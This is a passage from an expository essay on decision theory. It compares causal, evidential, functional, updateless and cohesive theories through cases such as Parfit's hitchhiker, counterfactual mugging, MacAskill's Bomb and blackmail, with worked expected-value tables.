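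Defenders of the rule-based view reply that a theory of rational choice should not handicap the people who follow it. McClennen described his book as a brief for rationality "as a positive capacity, not a liability". In his dissertation, Greene adds that this makes rationality help explain what happens in the world. If rational people tend to do better than irrational people with equally accurate beliefs, we can predict who will succeed and expect people to drift over time towards the rules that work, because those who follow other rules keep getting hurt. Parfit could accept this prediction, since people who often met armed robbers might well learn to carry the drug, but he could still call what they did after taking it crazy.

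Parfit also argues that no good theory can guarantee that being rational will never make people worse off. Someone might reward people for reasoning badly about ordinary facts. Bad reasoning would then be in their interests, but nobody would therefore call it good reasoning. He thinks the same is true when people are rewarded for choosing badly.

This example differs from Newcomb's problem, though. A person who pays for bad reasoning cares about how people think, whereas the predictor rewards one-boxing however the agent arrives at it. Parfit could agree that being rational sometimes leaves people worse off even when nobody has set out to penalise it, and the robbery makes this easier to accept. The man's sanity puts him at a disadvantage while the robber is in the house, but no one takes this to show that sanity is irrational.

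The rule-based view has its own drawback, which is clear in the transparent problem. The agent can see the million and the thousand and knows she can take both, yet she leaves the thousand behind. She can say that people like her are the ones who find the million there. This is true, but it was already true before she chose, and taking the thousand now would not remove a dollar from the other box.

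Greene's experiments do not show which of these drawbacks is worse. He says it is sometimes better to test acts and sometimes better to test decision rules. He tests rules when the subject is rationality because he thinks rationality should not be a handicap. A two-boxer who does not share that view can accept every result in the table and still take both boxes.

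## Policies chosen before the facts are known

Greene thinks an agent should follow the plan with the highest expected value "at the beginning", whether or not she ever thought of it. This plan is the ex ante optimal policy, the one with the highest expected utility under the probabilities she had, or would have had, at some point before she made her observations. By this standard, she should do what the policy prescribes for her present situation, even if another act would now serve her better.

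In most everyday choices this standard changes nothing. Suppose a woman will look at the sky before deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The value of her policy is

EU(policy) = Σ P(o | policy) × U(policy(o), o)

where o runs over the things she might observe, P(o | policy) is the probability that she observes o if she has this policy, and U(policy(o), o) is the expected utility of then doing what the policy says. Her policy has no bearing on the weather, so the probabilities are the same for every policy, and she gets the highest total by picking the best act for each kind of sky. She can just as well look first and choose afterwards. This no longer works if what she observes depends on someone's prediction of her. Her policy then affects the probabilities, and an act that costs her something after a certain observation may still belong to the best policy, because being prepared to do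 it makes that observation more likely.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The Parfit's hitchhiker problem shows how large the difference can be. A woman who cares only about her survival and her money is dying in the desert when a driver stops. He will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him $1,000 from a cash machine once they arrive. He can't make her pay, but he can predict with 99 percent accuracy whether she would. Yudkowsky and Soares count being left to die as a loss of $1,000,000.

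| | Chance of rescue | Average loss overall | Loss once in town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | 99% | $10,990 | $1,000 |
| Would refuse | 1% | $990,000 | $0 |

A woman who would pay loses $10,990 on average (0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000), and one who would refuse loses $990,000 (0.99 × $1,000,000). Paying is therefore the better policy by $979,010, and it remains better as long as the driver's accuracy is above about 50.03 percent. But a woman who has reached the town is already safe, and refusing saves her $1,000.

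The three decision rules differ in what they have her compare when she is standing at the cash machine. Let V be the value of the outcome, x her observation that she is in town, and a the act under consideration. The rules tell her to choose the a that maximises:

- EDT: E(V | x, a)
- CDT: E(V | x, do(a))
- FDT: E(V | do(output for x = a))

E is the expected value, and "do" means that she imagines setting something to a particular value and changing only what depends on it.

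A follower of EDT refuses to pay. While she was in the desert, news that she was going to pay would have been excellent, since it would have meant that the driver had rescued her. Now she already knows she has been rescued, so the only news she would get from paying is that she is $1,000 poorer. A follower of CDT also refuses, because paying has no good effects. If they can foresee that they will refuse, neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver nearly always leaves them behind.

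A follower of FDT pays. She assumes that the driver worked out what her decision procedure would tell her to do in town, so when she imagines a different output, she also imagines a different prediction. By her calculation, paying loses $10,990 on average and refusing loses $990,000. The formula for FDT does not condition on her observation x before the "do", because she does not first rule out the possibility that she is still in the desert. Her observation only determines which output of the procedure she is now choosing.

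When a follower of FDT considers refusing to pay her rescuer, she imagines that she is probably dying in the desert, although she can see the cash machine in front of her. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT also requires people to imagine impossible things. A follower of CDT who faces a perfect predictor imagines changing her act while the prediction stays the same, which would make the perfect predictor wrong. They think the only difference is the practical one that followers of FDT get rescued. This returns the argument to whether success is the right test.

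Many people feel that the woman should pay, yet most think that in Newcomb's problem, an agent who can see the million should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that these are the same problem, because in each case someone grants a benefit worth a million to an agent they expect to give up a thousand. They suspect that the wording affects people's judgement, since people picture money on a table in one story and a dying woman who is saved and then cheats her rescuer in the other.

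Moral feelings may explain more of the intuition that the woman should pay than this suggests. In a comment under a blog post on binding, Schwarz wonders how much of the case for FDT depends on assuming that people care only about things like money or years in prison. If the woman would rather lose $1,000 than betray her rescuer, she should pay under all three rules. The intuition is therefore weak evidence for FDT unless people still have it when they imagine someone who doesn't mind betraying her rescuer.

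### Binding

Followers of CDT and EDT would both gladly bind themselves to pay if they could do it before the driver made his prediction. The woman might, for example, give her bank an irrevocable order to pay him when she reaches the town. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that when an agent does badly only because she cannot bind herself, her decision rule is not at fault. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, calls this the Binding Principle.

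One of their cases has no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one after another, finishing in two minutes. A piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she must leave the Garden of Eden and loses 10. Accepting any one piece can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite number, so she always does better by taking the piece in front of her, whatever she does about the rest. If she regards her choices as independent of each other, both CDT and EDT permit her to take every piece, which leaves her with −9, whereas refusing them all would leave her with 0. If she could bind herself at the start to take only the first hundred, she would get almost the entire apple and stay in the Garden.

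Meacham distinguishes two senses of the ability to bind oneself. It can mean having an extra option, like the order to the bank, or having the willpower to carry out whatever one has planned. Only the extra option helps here. A woman with perfect willpower who follows CDT at every step will still refuse to pay in town, because paying would violate CDT.

The Binding Principle would help EDT in the dispute about wealth. In the baseball case, a follower of EDT who could bind herself would commit to betting on the Yankees before the predictor spoke, and would earn the same 70 cents a game as a follower of CDT. In the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, she would bind herself to take one box before she saw the contents. So neither case would count against EDT. But a follower of CDT would still end up poorer in Newcomb's problem if the predictor had made the forecast before the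 agent was born. The agent could do nothing to affect the forecast, so she would see no point in binding herself to one-box.

The principle also excuses some of CDT's failures. In Reed Richter's longer version of the story about Death, the man stands in the desert between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour from each. Night will fall in five hours, and jackals will then eat anyone still in the desert. As he walks towards Aleppo, he becomes more confident that Death is waiting there, and by CDT, he should then turn around. The same thing happens on the way to Damascus. He wanders back and forth for four hours, tired and thirsty, until he has to run for the nearer city. If he could bind himself to one city, he would reach it in an hour.

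Meacham thinks these excuses fail. An agent who can bind herself has options that the original agent lacks, so she faces a different decision problem. A rule that would serve her well may still serve the original agent badly. Omniscience would help an agent too, but that doesn't excuse a rule that gives terrible advice to people who aren't omniscient.

He suggests that people confuse the principle with a more reasonable one, that a bad result isn't the fault of any particular decision rule if no rule could avoid it without self-binding. But this does not excuse CDT or EDT in the desert, because a woman whose rule required her to pay in town would survive without binding herself. A two-boxer will answer that such a rule would save her only by prescribing the wrong act once she arrived. The argument about binding therefore also depends on whether to judge the rule or the act.

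In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz is more sympathetic to Arntzenius and his colleagues. He accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that ideally rational agents can bind themselves. Such agents would bind themselves to one-box if they learned about Newcomb's predictor in advance. But he compares the agent who later takes one box to an automaton, because she has no options left to weigh and simply carries out the plan. So although a rational agent can end up taking one box, she can't rationally decide to take it.

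This helps Schwarz explain what his students say. When he taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, he found that few of the one-boxers used EDT's reasoning. They argued that committing to one box would make the million likely, and many of them agreed that the same argument works when the boxes are transparent. Schwarz denies that this argument gives someone who has made no commitment and is looking at the boxes a reason to one-box.

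### Choosing as if bound

Yudkowsky and Soares think it does give her a reason. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to do something, it must also be rational to behave predictably as if one had. Binding requires foresight and often costs money, whereas a follower of FDT gets the same benefits by doing what she would have bound herself to do. They also find it suspicious that, by CDT's own standard, people should stop following CDT before they meet a predictor, though some of its defenders, including Joyce, accept this.

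Meacham turned the idea of choosing as if bound into a formula. The "cohesive expected utility" of a comprehensive strategy is

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

Under cohesive decision theory, an agent should find the comprehensive strategy with the highest sum of ic(w : CS) × iu(w) over all w, and do what it prescribes for the problem she faces. A comprehensive strategy is a policy that covers every decision problem she could face, and CS is the proposition that she acts on it. Each w is a complete way the world could be, and iu(w) is the utility she initially assigned to it. The term ic(w : CS) is her initial degree of belief in w on the supposition that she acts on the strategy. In the evidential version, this is the conditional probability of w given CS, and in the causal version it is the probability that w would come about if she acted on the strategy.

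The hitchhiker's present beliefs still affect what she does, because Meacham defines a decision problem by the agent's current beliefs, values and options. In town, she believes that she is there, and the strategy specifies what to do when she believes this. But her present beliefs aren't used to score the strategy. In the evidential version, a strategy of paying scores −$10,990 and a strategy of refusing scores −$990,000, so she pays. Unlike a resolute chooser, she needn't have made a plan beforehand.

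It is not obvious what her initial beliefs are. Meacham thinks it would be arbitrary to use the first ones that she happened to have. He prefers the ones she ought to have had if she had no evidence whatsoever, and also mentions those with which an ideal person in her position would have started. For someone unsure of her initial beliefs, he offers a second formula:

CoEU₂(CS) = Σ cr(icᵢ) Σ icᵢ(w : CS) × u(w)

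Each icᵢ is a set of initial beliefs that the agent might have had, cr(icᵢ) is the probability she now assigns to having had them, and u gives her current utilities. The first sum runs over the sets of initial beliefs and the second over the worlds. Like CDT and EDT, this version relies only on what the agent believes and wants now.

Cohesive decision theory also has some odd implications. Suppose an alcoholic likes the atmosphere in a bar but believes that she will start drinking if she goes. Under EDT, she should stay at home. But the best strategy is to go and not drink, so under cohesive decision theory she should go. Meacham acknowledges this result. It arises because the theory scores each strategy as if the agent will follow all of it, even when she has reason to doubt that she will.

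FDT needs an account of what else changes when the agent imagines a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relevant relation "subjunctive dependence". Two calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7,336 when someone enters 6,288 + 1,048. Neither result causes the other, but both depend on the value of the function that the calculators compute. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe writes down what one calculator shows, her note depends on the sum too. But if both calculators happen to be pink, their colours do not depend on each other, because painting one green would leave the other pink.

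FDT distinguishes between predictors and lesions. A good predictor uses a model of the agent to work out what her decision procedure will recommend, so the prediction depends on that procedure. A lesion may be correlated with smoking, but it would be there whatever the procedure recommended. This is why FDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem.

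The main weakness of this account is that it requires the agent to imagine a function giving a different output for the same input, which is logically impossible. If FDT's output for the hitchhiker is to pay, then imagining that its output is to refuse is like imagining a different answer to the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore supply the formula with a map of what depends on what. They admit that nobody yet knows how to work out such a map from evidence, and regard this as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. Mathematicians do reason sensibly about what would follow from claims that may turn out to be impossible, and Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a sign that the problem is solvable.

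Updateless decision theory, which goes back to a 2009 forum post by Wei Dai, differs from most theories in which probabilities it uses. Under most theories, an agent revises her probabilities whenever she learns something and then chooses. An updateless agent scores policies by her prior, the probabilities she had before making any observations, and never revises them for this purpose. When she observes something, she does what the best policy prescribes for that case.

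| | What the agent compares | What changes when she imagines an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesive decision theory | Strategies for every decision problem, scored by her initial beliefs | Whatever is correlated with the strategy, or whatever it would cause |
| FDT | Outputs of her decision procedure for the present observation | Whatever depends subjunctively on the procedure |
| Updateless decision theory | Policies, scored by her prior | The idea of using the prior leaves this open |

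Cohesive decision theory is updateless because it scores strategies by initial beliefs. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise prefer a version of FDT that chooses whole policies, though as far as they can tell, it differs from the simpler version only in problems with several agents. The hitchhiker has only one choice to make, so it doesn't matter which version she follows. In the smoking lesion problem, if an agent initially regards a strategy of smoking as evidence that she has the lesion, the evidential version of cohesive decision theory may recommend not smoking, while FDT and the causal version recommend smoking.

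An agent who scores policies by her prior also has no reason to pay to avoid information the way Eva does in Wells's case. With the information, she can still follow any policy she could have followed without it, by planning to do the same thing whatever she learns. Her best policy with the information is therefore at least as good as her best policy without it, unless someone else treats her differently because she has the information.

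### Which earlier standpoint

Telling an agent to choose the policy that was best beforehand doesn't tell her how far back to go. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, illustrate the difficulty with a predictor who bases her forecast on the agent's genes. The best policy then depends both on the standpoint and on whether one scores policies causally or evidentially:

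| Standpoint | Causal scoring | Evidential scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent is born, as if she could choose her genes | One box | One box |
| After her birth, before she knows what is in the opaque box | Two boxes | One box |
| After she has seen inside the opaque box | Two boxes | Two boxes |

A commitment to one-box is useless under causal scoring once the agent has her genes, because it can no longer affect the forecast, but it is still good news under evidential scoring until she looks inside the box. The same difficulty arises in Greene's test of decision rules. Cooper and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by defining the ex ante optimal policy evidentially, which amounts to evaluating policies causally from a point so early that every correlation is still an effect of the policy.

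FDT doesn't seem to require choosing a time, since a forecast can depend on a decision procedure no matter when the predictor made it. But it does require deciding whether the forecast depends on the agent's procedure. If the predictor uses the genes to reconstruct how the agent will reason, it does, and she should take one box. If the predictor has only noticed that people with a certain gene tend to take one box, the gene looks more like the lesion, and she should take both. The right choice could therefore differ between two predictors with the same track record.

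One might try to settle the matter by going back as far as possible, to a point where the agent has no evidence at all. But at that point, she doesn't know which problems she will face. Schwarz describes one that he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same as before, but the demon has put the million in the opaque box only if she predicted that the agent would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone who faces Newcomb's Revenge takes both boxes, and if the predictions are accurate, the winnings are:

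| Policy for Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

One-boxing gains $999,000 in the first problem and loses $1,000,000 in the second. If an agent will face one of the two, one-boxing is the better policy only if the probability of facing Newcomb's problem is above about 50.03 percent. If she initially thought the two equally likely, then by her prior she should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, even if she is now certain that she faces it. The evidential version of cohesive decision theory would imply this, although going back to initial beliefs was supposed to make one-boxing rational.

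Yudkowsky and Soares would call Newcomb's Revenge unfair by their definition. Schwarz sees no relevant difference from the original problem, since the demon in the original favours people disposed to one-box and the demon in Newcomb's Revenge favours people disposed to two-box. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, their definition only excludes the case from comparisons between decision rules. An agent who thinks she might meet such a demon still has the case in her prior.

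A better reply, from a reader of Schwarz's post, is that people constantly decide whom to trust by judging character, and those they judge trustworthy do well, whereas hardly anyone rewards the untrustworthy. If so, an agent with a policy like one-boxing does well in the world we live in. But this depends on how often certain situations arise, which an agent without any evidence could not know. The agent therefore has to judge policies when she knows what the world is like but not yet what is in the box, and none of these theories explains why that is the right standpoint.

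### Recovering the best policy from CDT

Cooper and colleagues ask whether CDT could lead an agent to the ex ante optimal policy without appeal to an earlier standpoint. They build on an older suggestion that the agent in Newcomb's problem might be a simulation. If the predictor forecasts her choice by simulating her exactly, the simulation has the same thoughts as she does, so she can't tell which of the two she is.

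Suppose she gives each possibility a probability of one half. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If she is the real agent, taking one box costs her $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by CDT's formula, by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. This assumes the simulation wants the real agent to get the money.

A fallible predictor complicates the calculation. A predictor who is right 75 percent of the time might toss a coin, simulate the agent if it lands tails, and decide at random whether to fill the box if it lands heads. Philosophers disagree about what probability the agent should assign to being the simulation. "Halfers" keep the probability of tails at one half and split it equally between the simulation and the real agent, so the simulation gets one quarter. "Thirders" weight each situation by how often it is expected to occur.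 The real agent after heads, the real agent after tails and the simulation each occur half the time, so each gets one third.

Thirders and halfers both one-box in this case, but they disagree about predictors who are barely better than chance. Let t be the probability that the predictor runs a simulation, so that the predictor's accuracy is (1 + t)/2. A thirder assigns probability t/(1 + t) to being the simulation and 1/(1 + t) to being the real agent. For her, one-boxing is better when t × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000, which means the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005. One-boxing becomes the better policy ex ante at the same threshold. A halfer assigns probability only t/2 to being the simulation, and she doesn't one-box until the accuracy is above roughly 0.501. Between these two figures, a halfer who follows CDT two-boxes even though one-boxing is the better policy. Earlier work by Michele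 Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein implies that thirders don't have this problem when all the dependence comes from exact copies.

Cooper and colleagues extend this result to cases where other parts of the world depend on the agent less directly. In their model she can randomise, and a function maps her choice probabilities to the probabilities with which those parts choose. They prove that, under two main assumptions, some suitable set of beliefs about where she is will make CDT permit every ex ante optimal policy. The function must be differentiable, with no jumps or sharp corners, and the other parts must randomise independently on each occasion once their probabilities are fixed.

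CDT permits a policy here if an agent who expects to follow it sees nothing to gain by departing from it. This condition is weak, and some much worse policies also meet it. In one example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora, who takes a memory-erasing drug and chooses twice. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate each time with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora would behave this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time and matched the majority with probability 5/6. Dorothea therefore assigns probability 6/7 to being one of the six simulations and 1/7 to being the real Dorothea.

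| Policy that CDT permits | Dorothea's expected utility |
|---|---|
| Cooperate with probability 0.88 | 2.19 |
| Always defect | 2.08 |
| Cooperate with probability 0.36 | 1.68 |

The first of these is the best policy available to her and the last is the worst. CDT permits the worst because a small change in p makes almost no difference there, just as the ground is level at the bottom of a valley as well as the top of a hill. If she already expects to follow the best policy, she has no reason to change it, but CDT doesn't require her to expect this.

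Cooper and colleagues show that both assumptions matter. The result can fail if the others' choices are not independent, or if the dependence has jumps, as it would with a predictor who left the box empty whenever there was any chance of two-boxing. They prove that in at least one problem with a jump, CDT does not permit the best policy, whatever reasonable beliefs the agent has about where she is. By "reasonable" they mean, roughly, that she takes seriously the possibility of being any exact copy of herself that might exist, and gives no credence to being in a situation that has no chance of arising.

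A two-boxer may object to the beliefs that Cooper and colleagues' method requires. If the predictor runs a detailed simulation, the agent can reasonably wonder whether she is in it. But Cooper and colleagues want their method to work for other predictors too, and suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that will behave exactly as she does. The driver in the desert, for example, may have made his prediction just by looking at the woman's face. To reach the best policy by their method, she would still have to take seriously the possibility, when she is at the cash machine, that she is a thought in the driver's head.

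## Accepting a known loss for the sake of a policy

The hitchhiker who pays at the cash machine is $1,000 poorer, but she is alive because the driver predicted that she would pay. In other problems, the best policy requires an agent to give something up and get nothing back. This can look like self-sacrifice, a word people use for several different things, only one of which requires concern for others.

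A man who tears up a $100 note for no reason knowingly does something worse for himself than keeping it. A woman who bets $100 on a fair coin flip for a chance to win $10,000, and loses, is also $100 poorer, but her policy of taking such bets had an excellent expected payoff. A mother who gives her daughter $100 has less money too, but she would rather her daughter have it. Of the three, only the mother must care about someone other than herself.

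The gambler's loss is easy to accept because she didn't know how the coin would land when she bet. FDT and updateless decision theory sometimes require an agent to pay after seeing the coin land the wrong way. Like the man with the note, he knowingly makes himself worse off, and his reason is that the policy was a good bet.

### Counterfactual mugging

The best-known case of this kind is from Vladimir Nesov's forum post *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). An honest predictor tells a man that she tossed a fair coin and it landed tails, so she is asking him for $100. If it had landed heads, she would have given him $10,000, but only if she had predicted that he would pay her on tails. Paying will have no further effect, and he will never meet her again.

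Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. Now that the coin has landed tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is still worth nothing. Paying is the better policy even if the predictor is imperfect, as long as she is right with a probability above 0.505.

Followers of CDT and EDT refuse to pay, though they would have committed to paying if they had heard about the game before the coin toss. Nesov suggests they could have signed a contract that would cost them $1,000 if they refused. Followers of FDT or updateless decision theory pay without such a contract.

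Nesov rules out some easy reasons for paying. The man first hears about the game after the coin has landed, so refusing would not break a promise or abandon a plan. For readers who believe that the universe has many branches, Nesov adds that the coin landed tails in practically all of them, so practically no version of the man gets the $10,000. Otherwise he might pay for the sake of a version who does, which would be more like the mother's gift. A completely selfish man can still follow a policy of paying, because the only money that counts in its favour is money he might have received himself.

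The man's payment is harder to accept than the hitchhiker's because he has already failed to win the prize, whereas she has already been rescued. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) points out that the 0.5 in the calculation is the probability of heads before the toss. Paying would have a positive expected value if he gave heads even a 1 percent probability, but he now gives it a probability of zero.

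One of Nesov's readers tried to make paying seem natural with a lottery story. Only two $100 tickets are left, one of which wins $10,000, and the seller calls at a man's house while he is out. His friend Bob buys a ticket for him, it loses, and Bob asks the man for the $100. Another reader thought the man should pay, since the ticket had an expected value of $5,000 when Bob bought it. However, Bob has spent his own money and the man may want more favours from him, whereas the predictor has spent nothing and will never come back.

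A third reader imagined a second predictor, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse the first. If the man will meet exactly one of them, paying is the better policy only if the probability of meeting the second is below about 33 percent. He has now met the first predictor and has no evidence that the second exists, but an updateless agent still chooses using his prior, so he has the same difficulty as an agent who might have faced Newcomb's Revenge.

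### Bomb

Will MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes a case with higher stakes. A man must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and he will burn slowly to death if he takes that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago predicted his choice by running a simulation of him. If she predicted that he would take the right box, she put a bomb in the left one; otherwise she left it empty. Her predictions fail once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she expected him to take the right box. He has a happy life, he is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict his behaviour again.

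Under both CDT and EDT, the agent should pay the $100. Under FDT, he should take the left box even though he will burn, because if his decision procedure output "left", the simulation would have done so too, and the box would almost certainly be empty, saving him $100.

Let D be the sum of money that would be as bad for him to lose as burning to death. The two policies then compare as follows:

| | Expected loss beforehand | Loss once he sees the bomb |
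|---|---|---|
| Would take the left box | D ÷ 10²⁴ | D |
| Would take the right box | Almost exactly $100 | $100 |

Taking the left box is the better policy unless D is more than about 10²⁶ dollars. If D is $10 million, the risk of burning costs him far less than a trillionth of a cent. People take much greater risks with their lives to save much less than $100, for instance by crossing a road to get to a cheaper shop, which counts against the objection that no sum of money is worth any risk to his life.

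MacAskill thinks the man should ignore all this. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who knows the state of the world and what each act will get him should choose the act with the highest utility. Expected utility is a method for dealing with uncertainty, and the man has none. Some people say nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact, but MacAskill thinks a version of the principle for near-certainty would serve just as well.

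Guaranteed Payoffs also tells a selfish hitchhiker to keep her $1,000. Her problem has much the same structure as the other two, with different amounts and odds:

| | Known loss from following the policy | Chance beforehand of facing it | Advantage of the policy beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker | $1,000 | 99% | $979,010 |
| Counterfactual mugging | $100 | 50% | $4,950 |
| Bomb | Burning to death instead of paying $100 | 1 in a trillion trillion | Almost $100 |

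Many people want the hitchhiker to pay and the man to avoid the bomb, but neither Guaranteed Payoffs nor the last column gives both answers. They might say that an agent should accept a loss for the sake of a policy only if she has already benefited from it. But this would give the wrong answer in a case from *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a 2026 essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor wakes a man only if she predicts that, thirty years later, he will painfully cut off his own leg for no benefit. She is right 99.9 percent of the time, and waking up is very good for him. When the thirty years are over, he has enjoyed them because of his policy, yet it still seems crazy for him to cut off his leg. If so, people may want the hitchhiker to pay mainly because she owes the driver something.

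Two readers of MacAskill's critique found ways to avoid the bomb while still choosing by policy. The first noticed that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulation sees. If it sees an empty left box, it will take that box, so a real agent who sees a bomb there knows that the predictor has made a mistake. The best policy is then to take the left box when it is empty and the right box when it isn't. An updateless agent who sees the bomb will therefore pay $100 for the right box, like everyone else. MacAskill's objection works only if the simulation sees a bomb too.

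The second reader thought the man was more likely to have false information about the predictor than to have encountered such a rare error. That possibility also affects which policy he should choose. Suppose he initially thought there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that the predictor plants the bomb regardless of what he would do. With D at $10 million, a policy of taking the left box would then have an expected loss of about $10,000, so he should take the right box. FDT is therefore unlikely to require anyone with ordinary doubts to take the box with the bomb. But MacAskill can stipulate that the man has no such doubts, and some defenders of FDT are willing to accept the case as he describes it.

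### A bet that has already lost

One of them is Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of the critique. He compares the man to a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, then complains that the bet looks irrational now that he knows the result. Demski thinks the gambler was right to bet and the man is right to take the left box.

Demski thinks he can use the odds because they are part of the problem. He holds that anyone who poses a decision problem should have in mind some reliable way of putting agents into it, and he judges agents by how they do over that whole process. Agents who would take the left box hardly ever see a bomb. If MacAskill had described only a box with a bomb and a box that costs $100, FDT would recommend paying too. Followers of CDT and EDT see no difference between this problem and the original, but followers of FDT see them as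 quite different.

But unlike a gambler who has lost and can't get his stake back, the man hasn't lost anything yet and can still leave for $100. He is more like a gambler who has seen the dice fall and can still withdraw his stake. Demski could answer that no casino would offer good odds to someone it expected to do that. This is a good reason to become a gambler who never withdraws, but MacAskill can accept it and still say that withdrawing is rational once the dice have fallen.

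MacAskill's other objection to Demski's standard is that a prior can be out of date. Suppose a man expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and found that he prefers hummus. MacAskill thinks the man would have to choose avocado if he judged by his prior. Demski replies that a policy can respond to evidence. By the man's prior, a policy of choosing whichever sandwich he turns out to prefer is better than always choosing avocado.

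This reply succeeds and clarifies what is in dispute. An updateless agent who sees the bomb still gives as much weight as before to the cases in which the box would have been empty.

### Blackmail and the simulated victim

Schwarz similarly objects to FDT's advice to a man who faces ruin unless he pays a blackmailer $1. FDT tells him to refuse, which Schwarz calls "insane" because the man has already received the demand and can't choose not to have received it. In Schwarz's case, the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the man will never be in such a situation again, so refusing can't deter anyone. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

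One reader replied that if the blackmailer were infallible, a follower of FDT could never receive the demand, so the case in which the follower ruins himself would be impossible. Schwarz answered that he had meant a blackmailer who can make mistakes. He prefers to test a theory by its results in a wide range of problems, regardless of how people came to face them.

Another defender of FDT argued that the man might be hypothetical, existing only in the blackmailer's reasoning about what would happen if she made the demand. On this view, he is probably hypothetical if he refuses. Schwarz replied that the man is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

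People similarly defend taking the left box by saying that the man might be the predictor's simulation. Bentham's Bulldog replies that if the simulation isn't conscious, a conscious man knows he isn't the simulation, and that if he is the simulation and is selfish, he has no reason to care whether a real man somewhere else saves $100. The first reply is doubtful, since a simulation that reasoned exactly like the man would also conclude that it was conscious.

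The second answer is stronger, and one of MacAskill's readers developed it further. A selfish man who can't tell whether he is real or simulated should take the right box. If he is simulated, the simulation will end as soon as he chooses, so the choice doesn't matter to him. If he is real, he avoids burning to death. The reader pointed out that updateless decision theory can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns value to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is the agent. An agent who follows it must therefore be altruistic towards his copies.

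Whether a costly policy requires altruism depends on the reason for following it. Another reader noted that a selfish man, before he opened his eyes, would have wanted for his own sake to bind himself to taking the left box. But a man who takes the left box because he might be the simulation has to care about someone else's $100. If he doesn't, his only possible reason to take the left box and burn is that he would have wanted to bind himself to it before he opened his eyes.

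Schwarz thinks a better way to produce people who resist blackmail is to change what they want. A man with enough pride would rather be ruined, and take the blackmailer down with him, than pay. Refusing is then not a loss by his own standards, and CDT recommends it. Schwarz adds that evolution could have achieved much the same result as FDT by giving people pride and concern for others. This is his answer to the argument that we should expect evolution to have favoured people who choose as FDT recommends, because situations like blackmail and the prisoner's dilemma have probably come up often in human history. If Schwarz had to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a follower of CDT who cares about other people. This agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but hardly anyone ever meets a predictor like the one in that problem.

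### Whether FDT gives definite answers

MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about what FDT recommends, because its recommendations depend on whether two physical processes run the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. If the minus sign marks negative numbers on both, the calculators compute different functions, but if it marks positive numbers on the foreign one, they compute the same function and write the answers differently. MacAskill thinks no fact about the machines themselves determines which is true. A reader of the 2026 essay replied that philosophers of mind have long worked on this question, and that an account by David Chalmers plausibly answers it. The reader thinks the calculators run the same algorithm with different labels.

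MacAskill next objects that FDT's advice can change suddenly. Suppose a physical condition makes people inclined to one-box and also causes money to appear in the opaque box. FDT treats this like the smoking lesion and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose that someone checks for the condition and puts the money in when she finds it. FDT would presumably recommend one box, because she is making a prediction. MacAskill finds it arbitrary that her involvement matters so much. If the observer were made gradually less sophisticated, a tiny change in her would at some point reverse the advice. Demski replies that every theory based on expected utility has such points, since an act worth 0.999 is wrong when the alternative is worth 1, and a small change can make it right.

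Schwarz also raises the problem of what an agent should hold fixed when she imagines that FDT gave a different answer to the problem in front of her. If its answers to other problems might change too, FDT could recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. He wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares don't instead have her suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain way, which involves nothing mathematically impossible.

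Bentham's Bulldog concludes that FDT gives no answer in any standard case, which would make it hard to fault FDT for recommending that the man burn. But the predictor in Bomb simulates him, and FDT's advice is clearest in cases like that. Demski reaches the same recommendation without FDT's impossible suppositions, by representing the problem as a game with one player and some chance events. The best strategy from the start of the game includes taking the left box on seeing a bomb, even though this is the worst possible move from that point on. So a better definition of "same procedure" might help FDT with the calculators, but not with Bomb.

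### A theory about commitment

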